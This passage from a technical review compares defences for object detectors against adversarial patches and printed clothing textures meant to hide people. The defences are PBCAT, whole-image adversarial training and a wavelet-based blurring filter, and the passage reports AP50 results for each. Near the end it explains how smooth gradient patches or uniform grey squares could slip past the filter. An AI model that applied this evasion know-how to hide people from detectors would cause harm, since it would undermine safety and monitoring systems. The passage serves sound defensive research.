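PBCAT was only slightly better than whole-image training against small patches that were optimised separately for each image and covered 1% to 5% of each object's box. With Faster R-CNN, AP50 for people was 17.5% after ordinary training, 30.1% after whole-image training and 34.5% after PBCAT. With FCOS and DN-DETR, PBCAT scored about one point higher than whole-image training. Most of the gain against these patches therefore came from training on faint changes across the whole image.

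### Why faint changes can help against patches

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the output is the sum of every pixel's brightness times a weight wᵢ. If each pixel can change by up to ε, the output can move by at most

ε · Σ |wᵢ| over the whole image

A patch that can change its pixels by up to 1 moves the output by at most

Σ |wᵢ| over the patch

Suppose a linear model takes 10,000 pixels as input and all its weights have size 0.001. With ε = 4/255, a faint change to the whole image moves the output by up to 0.16, and a patch of 800 pixels moves it by up to 0.8. If training halves every weight, both effects halve, so the patch loses influence whatever it looks like. This is a form of bounded local influence.

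But whole-image training limits only the total size of the weights. If the remaining weights total 5 in size and all lie in one area of 800 pixels, a faint change moves the output by 0.08, while a patch in that area can move it by 5. Larger patches also keep more influence because they cover more of the weights. In a real network the weights interact, so the effect of small changes is an even less reliable guide to the effect of large ones.

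Large optimised patterns defeat whole-image training. In the clothing study by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, a Faster R-CNN trained this way had an average precision of 93.7% for people in randomly patterned clothes, but only 6.0% when the pattern was optimised pixel by pixel against it. Both patterns cover the same clothes, so the drop comes from false evidence in the optimised pattern, and the detector is clearly not occlusion invariant. The study doesn't include PBCAT. Testing it on both random and freely optimised clothes would show how much of its gain remains when the attacker isn't limited to camouflage or a repeating tile.

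Some of PBCAT's robustness may come from its starting network, a ResNet-50 that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues consider such a network necessary for detectors, and left out the YOLO family because none was available for it. They also tested another whole-image method that did not start from one. It did about as well against AdvPatch (54.6%) but scored only 1.4% against AdvTexture, compared with 30.5%. The methods differ in other ways too, so the starting network may not explain the whole gap.

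### Patches made for another detector

Li and colleagues tested PBCAT with a naturalistic patch made with the GNAP method. They optimised the patch against an ordinary Faster R-CNN, then transferred it to the PBCAT version. The ordinary detector had an AP50 of 54.4% and the PBCAT version 86.3%, but the comparison favours PBCAT because the patch was not optimised against it.

Testing a trained detector on attacks made for an untrained one can make it look far more robust than it is. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used videos of people in printed AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, made to fool an ordinary Faster R-CNN. That detector scored 0.2% on AdvTexture and 5.9% on AdvCaT. After whole-image adversarial training, it scored 99.0% and 100%. But when the team optimised both kinds of clothing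 against the trained detector in simulation, it scored only 29.1% and 39.6%. Attacks often lose some strength in print, but the printed clothes still worked almost perfectly on the ordinary detector, so most of the gap probably arises because they weren't optimised against the trained one.

So the 86.3% doesn't show whether an image generator could find another natural-looking picture that hides people from the PBCAT detector. Testing this would require repeating the GNAP search with gradients from that detector and comparing the result with an unoptimised picture of the same size.

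### Whole-image training with a wavelet filter

The 2026 study proposes a follow-up to this line of work, called Adversarial Spectrum Defense, from a team that overlaps with PBCAT's. It leaves the whole-image-trained detector as it is and puts a filter in front of it. The filter uses wavelets, which measure contrast at several scales and also show where in the image it occurs. For a block of four pixels, with a and b above c and d, one of the three wavelet values is

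½ (b + d − a − c)

The filter measures contrast in three ways. The first measure is large when the right side of an area is brighter than the left, the second compares top with bottom, and the third compares the two diagonals. The filter repeats these measurements on coarser versions of the image, blurs areas whose contrast exceeds a threshold, and passes the image to the detector. The whole process is run with zero to three scales, and the resulting boxes are merged.

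The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN under attacks that take the defence into account. AdvTshirt is a patch on a shirt and is larger than AdvPatch.

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole-image training | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Filter only | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Both | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

Whole-image training alone gave almost no protection against the larger patch on a shirt. The study doesn't test PBCAT, but in Li and colleagues' very similar tests, PBCAT scored lower than this combination on AdvPatch and AdvTexture and slightly higher on AdvCaT. The extra gain comes from a filter that blurs areas of strong contrast, so it isn't evidence that the detector itself has learned to ignore covered regions.

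Zhang, Chang and colleagues argue that the two parts together handle every pattern, because any pattern weak enough to escape the filter must also be faint, and whole-image training deals with faint changes. But they prove only that a faint change produces small wavelet values, and a large change can produce them too. A plain grey square, for example, has wavelet values of zero everywhere inside it, however much it differs from what it covers.

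A smooth patch can also get through the filter. If brightness rises by s per pixel, the wavelet values at the three scales are s, 4s and 16s, and the thresholds are 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68. For a patch that runs evenly from black to white over 42 pixels, s is about 0.024, and the largest value is 0.39, below its threshold of 0.68. The filter would leave the inside of this patch alone, although the border might trigger it.

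A patch must fool the detector as well as get through the filter. One of the team's attacks searched for patches that do both by adding a penalty on the wavelet values, which favours smooth patterns. It was the most damaging of their three attacks on the combined defence, but AP50 was still 88.0%. This is some evidence that whole-image training helps against smooth patches, at least small ones. However, the team tried only one weight for the penalty. Neither they nor Li and colleagues report searches that start from pictures or filter out fine detail throughout, as Metzen and colleagues' did.
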